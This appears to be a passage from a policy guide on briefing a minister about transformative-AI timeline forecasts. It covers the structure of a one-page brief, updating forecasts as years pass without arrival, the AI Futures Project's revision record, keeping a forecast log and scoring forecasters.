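> We tested the plans against three futures. In the first, transformative AI arrives in 2029, only months after a new inspectorate could open. In the second, it arrives in 2045, when today's rules are obsolete. In the third, it does not arrive this century. The staged plan limits the harm in the first future and wastes little money in the other two.

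This is the easiest version to picture, and the only one so far that mentions a plan. It leaves out how likely each future is. It also skips the 2030s, although the average of the three forecasts gives a 26% chance of arrival between 2031 and 2040.

The version with bounds is the shortest:

> Our three forecasters put the chance of transformative AI by the end of 2030 at between 6% and 50%. We have no good way to choose a number in between.

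The disagreement is now visible and tied to a date. But the minister can't tell that two of the three forecasters put the probability at 20% or below, what happens after 2030, or what to do in response.

A combined version takes longer to read:

> We recommend starting now to set up a small AI inspectorate, which will take two years. It should be ready before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress. Our forecasters put the chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 at 50% (Ames), 20% (Burke) and 6% (Cole), and by the end of 2040 at 80%, 50% and 25%. They give a 3% to 25% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never. The evidence is limited and they disagree about what it means, so the true chance could lie outside these figures. If recruitment starts promptly, this plan is the best choice, or close to it,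 under all three forecasts. We would expand the inspectorate if AI agents completed several original research projects without help, and reconsider it if their progress on long tasks stalled for a year. We will review the figures in June 2027.

The minister still can't see from this version that "the best choice, or close to it" depends on educated guesses about losses, or why Ames and Cole disagree. A short annex can cover both.

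### The one-page brief

A full page has room for a little more than the combined paragraph. A sensible order is:

1. The decision, and the last date on which it can still make a difference.
2. The event, defined well enough for two strangers to agree on whether it has happened.
3. Each forecaster's probability by two dates, and for "after 2100 or never".
4. The strength of the evidence and the main reason for the disagreement.
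5. What each option would cost if AI came early, and if it came late.
6. The signposts and the date of the next review.
7. Who the forecasters are, what interests they have, and when they gave their figures.

The decision comes first so that the minister knows which numbers to look at. Before sending the page, the briefer can check it for five common faults.

| Fault | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
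| Undefined event | "AGI could arrive by 2030." | Name an observable effect, such as a doubling of the rate of scientific progress |
| Lone median | "Forecasters expect it in 2039." | "On average they give a 25% chance by the end of 2030 and 52% by the end of 2040." |
| "Likely" without a number | "It is likely by 2050." | "They give a 40% to 90% chance by the end of 2050." |
| Nothing for "later or never" | "It will come in 2029, 2045 or 2070." | Add the 3% to 25% chance that it comes after 2100 or never |
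| Undisclosed interests | "An expert warns that it could come next year." | Say who employs the expert and what the expert campaigns for |

The last fault is easy to miss, because most people who follow AI closely enough to forecast it have some stake in it. Heads of AI companies need investors to believe that the technology will soon be valuable. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a slowdown. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which contains the group's newest forecast, also calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. A minister should know this, even though it doesn't make the group's dates wrong and the group may well want a pause because of them.

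### When nothing has happened yet

A forecast needs revising even if the forecaster learns only that AI has not arrived. Ames's forecast can be pictured as 100 equally likely futures, with transformative AI arriving by the end of 2027 in 10 of them and by the end of 2030 in 50. If 2027 ends without it, Ames can cross out those 10. AI arrives by the end of 2030 in 40 of the remaining 90, so the chance of arrival by then falls from 50% to about 44%.

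In general, if *F*(*t*) is the cumulative probability at date *t* and the event has not happened by then, the chance that it happens by a later date *T* is

(*F*(*T*) − *F*(*t*)) / (1 − *F*(*t*)).

The median moves too. Half of the 90 remaining futures is 45, so the new median is the date when the old forecast reached 10% + 45% = 55%. For Ames, that is the end of 2031, a year later than the old median.

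The more probability a forecaster puts on the near future, the more the forecast shifts when that period passes without arrival, even if the forecaster's view of how AI develops stays the same. If Ames had given 20% instead of 10% to arrival by the end of 2027, with the same figures for later dates, the chance of arrival by 2030 would fall to (50 − 20)/80 = 37.5% and the median would move to 2032.

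| Date of review, if AI has not arrived | Ames | Burke | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 50% by 2030, median 2030 | 20% by 2030, median 2040 | 6% by 2030, median 2060 |
| December 2027 | 44% by 2030, median 2031 | 17% by 2030, median 2042 | 5% by 2030, median 2061 |
| December 2028 | 34% by 2030, median 2033 | 11% by 2030, median 2044 | 4% by 2030, median 2062 |

(The medians assume that probability builds up evenly between the dates in each forecast.)

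This is consistent with the rule that forecasters who expect to move their forecast should move it now, because Ames doesn't expect the 50% to fall on average. There is a 10% chance that AI arrives in 2027, which would raise the forecast to 100%, and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which would lower it to 44.4%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes still average 50%.

Ames's median arrival date is four years away in December 2026 and still four years away in December 2027. If the AI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the median will be mid-2038, seven and a half years away. Any forecast with a long tail of late dates shifts later in this way, though a minister may reasonably suspect a forecaster whose date keeps receding.

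The suspicion is partly justified, because Cole gave the quiet years a higher probability than Ames did. A minister who trusted all three forecasters equally in December 2026 should multiply each one's weight by the probability they gave to no arrival, then scale the results to add up to 100%. By the end of 2028 those probabilities are 76% for Ames, 90% for the second forecaster and 98% for Cole, so Ames's weight falls from 33% to 29% and Cole's rises to 37%. By the end of 2030 Ames's weight would be 22%. Two years without arrival are therefore weak evidence against Ames's forecast, and four years would be much stronger evidence.

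The range of dates can also widen. Ames's 80% interval now runs from 2027 to 2050, but would run from 2029 to 2058 after two years without an arrival. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty, the project replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if AI came to look further off, because the probability would then spread over more years.

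### Announcing the revision in advance

Ord observes in the Forethought essay that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but that most people treat it as the moment they can start complaining. The time to deal with this is before the year arrives. A briefer could add two sentences to the combined paragraph:

> If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, these same forecasts will imply a 4% to 34% chance of its arriving by the end of 2030, and Ames's median will move from 2030 to 2033. These changes will result from time passing and will not mean that anyone has withdrawn a forecast.

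If a minister finds it odd that the expected arrival date moves later as years pass without AI arriving, life expectancy is a familiar comparison. A newborn might expect to live to about 80, while someone who is 80 can expect to live to nearly 90. Both figures come from the same actuarial table, so the second doesn't correct the first.

The revision can still change a decision. Cole's 4% would be below the 5% threshold for the cheap measure, which all three forecasters supported in 2026. Announcing the revision in advance prevents a false accusation of backtracking, but the ministry still has to redo its calculations.

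### Separating time from evidence

In practice, forecasters also learn new things during the year. To separate the effect of new information from the effect of time passing, the briefer can print three figures at each review: the old probability, the old probability adjusted for the time that has passed, and the new probability. Suppose that in December 2028 Ames gives a 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. The old figure was 50%, and time alone would have lowered it to 34%. So 16 points of the fall are due to time passing and 9 are due to something Ames has learned. The briefer should say what that was.

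The same news can lower the chance of an early date and raise the chance of a later one. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible. When it didn't appear, he lowered his odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. But METR's time horizons had followed a steady trend, which gave him some reason to trust that trend and so to raise his odds for 2033. He judged the first effect stronger overall. A briefing that reported only "timelines have lengthened" would leave out the reason to raise the odds for 2033.

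A date can also move because the forecaster has changed the question. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its published notes implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had been assuming no slowdown. It decided to assume no slowdown in all its forecasts from then on. Part of any difference between its August dates and earlier ones could therefore come from the new assumption, and readers can't tell how much from the dates alone.

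If a forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, a slowdown makes AI arrive later without showing that the forecast was wrong. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement. If governments reached one, a briefer would have to adjust every date and give the agreement as the reason.

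### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has published an unusually complete record of how its forecasts have changed. The table gives median dates, except in the last row.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Forecasts at the launch of *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; corrections to the old model, then a new one |
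| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | First use of the new model |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; better coding agents |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

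The passing of time explains little of this. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by two to three years in the nine months to January 2026, whereas even Ames, who puts a 10% chance on arrival in the first year, would move by only one year. The dates then moved earlier during 2026, and time passing without an arrival cannot make a forecast earlier.

The April revision combined responses to data with a personal judgement. According to the AI Futures Project, METR had changed how it measured time horizons, and new models had continued the fast trend. In response, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. A reader with the same data could reasonably reject that judgement.

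The largest revision came in November and concerned the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. On 10 November, all the forecasters said it would probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

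The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They published that figure, so readers can see how badly the model had done.

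They then ran the model again and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Crossing out Ames's futures when 2027 ends quietly works the same way, but uses a different fact. The simulated futures they kept had a median date of February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

A minister should hear about both this revision and its weaknesses. It rests heavily on one report, and others dispute whether AI caused the speed-up that METR measured. The forecasters also published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in the modelling, although they thought these very unlikely to undermine the conclusion. The post's full title adds "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and giving a year without a probability was a mistake after what happened to *AI 2027*.

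### Keeping a record

Forecasters forget why they changed their minds. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed the history of its forecasts in January 2026, Lifland could not remember exactly why his median for AGI had fallen to 2038 by the start of 2024, or why it fell again to 2035 that summer, though he thought that spending time with people who expected AGI sooner had contributed to the second drop. Kokotajlo's earliest entry, a median of 2070 in 2018, is a guess based on a Metaculus forecast in which he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

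A ministry can keep a log of its forecasts so that anyone who suspects it of quietly changing one can check what it said at the time. Each entry should record the exact wording of the statement, the definition of the event, the probability that it happens by each date, the assumptions about policy, the reasons for the estimate and the date of the entry. Officials should add a new entry for every revision and leave the old ones unchanged.

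The log should include some predictions that will come due soon. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but expresses a wish for more precision and for predictions about earlier stages. Without early predictions, a minister has to wait until the final date to learn whether a forecast was on track.

*AI 2027* included many numerical predictions, so its writers could check them against events. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo, gave each prediction for 2025 a pace, where 1 meant that reality was on schedule. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

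The overall grade depended on how the results were combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the published 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's estimated boost to the work of AI developers was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Both points are fair, and a ministry can avoid this dispute by deciding which predictions will count, and how to combine them, before the results come in.

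### Scoring a distribution or an interval

To score a distribution of dates, officials can treat each date in it as a separate yes-or-no forecast. They then average the squared gaps between probability and outcome, as in Friedman's test of security officials, so a lower score is better. Using the dates 2027, 2028 and 2030:

| Outcome | Ames | Burke | Cole |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI arrives in 2029 | 0.106 | 0.217 | 0.295 |
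| AI has not arrived by the end of 2030 | 0.106 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

Ames's score is the same either way because a forecast of 50% for 2030 is equally far from both outcomes. As long as AI has not arrived, the forecaster who gave it the lowest probability has the best score, and someone who said 0% would have a perfect score until AI arrived. A minister therefore shouldn't treat Cole's lead in 2028 as proof of better judgement. The forecasts for the three dates also concern a single event, so they are much less informative than three unrelated forecasts.

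Intervals are most useful for measurable quantities, such as METR's time horizon at the end of next year. About eight in ten of an adviser's 80% intervals should contain the true figure. Counting hits isn't enough, though, because an adviser could reach that rate by giving eight very wide intervals and two very narrow ones. A standard scoring rule prevents this by adding the interval's width to a penalty for missing, which for an 80% interval is ten times the distance by which it missed.

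Suppose one adviser says the time horizon will be between 10 and 40 hours, and another says between 5 and 100. If the horizon turns out to be 30 hours, the first scores 30 and the second 95, so the narrower interval does better. If it turns out to be 50 hours, the first scores 30 + 10 × 10 = 130, and the second still scores 95.

Officials should score an adviser's forecasts separately by subject. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions mostly held up, including the move from chatbots to AI agents, but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Nardo thinks these non-technical forces will increasingly determine what happens with AI. If so, an adviser who has been right about time horizons for five years deserves to be heard on next year's models, but has not yet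 shown the same skill at predicting how parliament, employers or China will respond to them.
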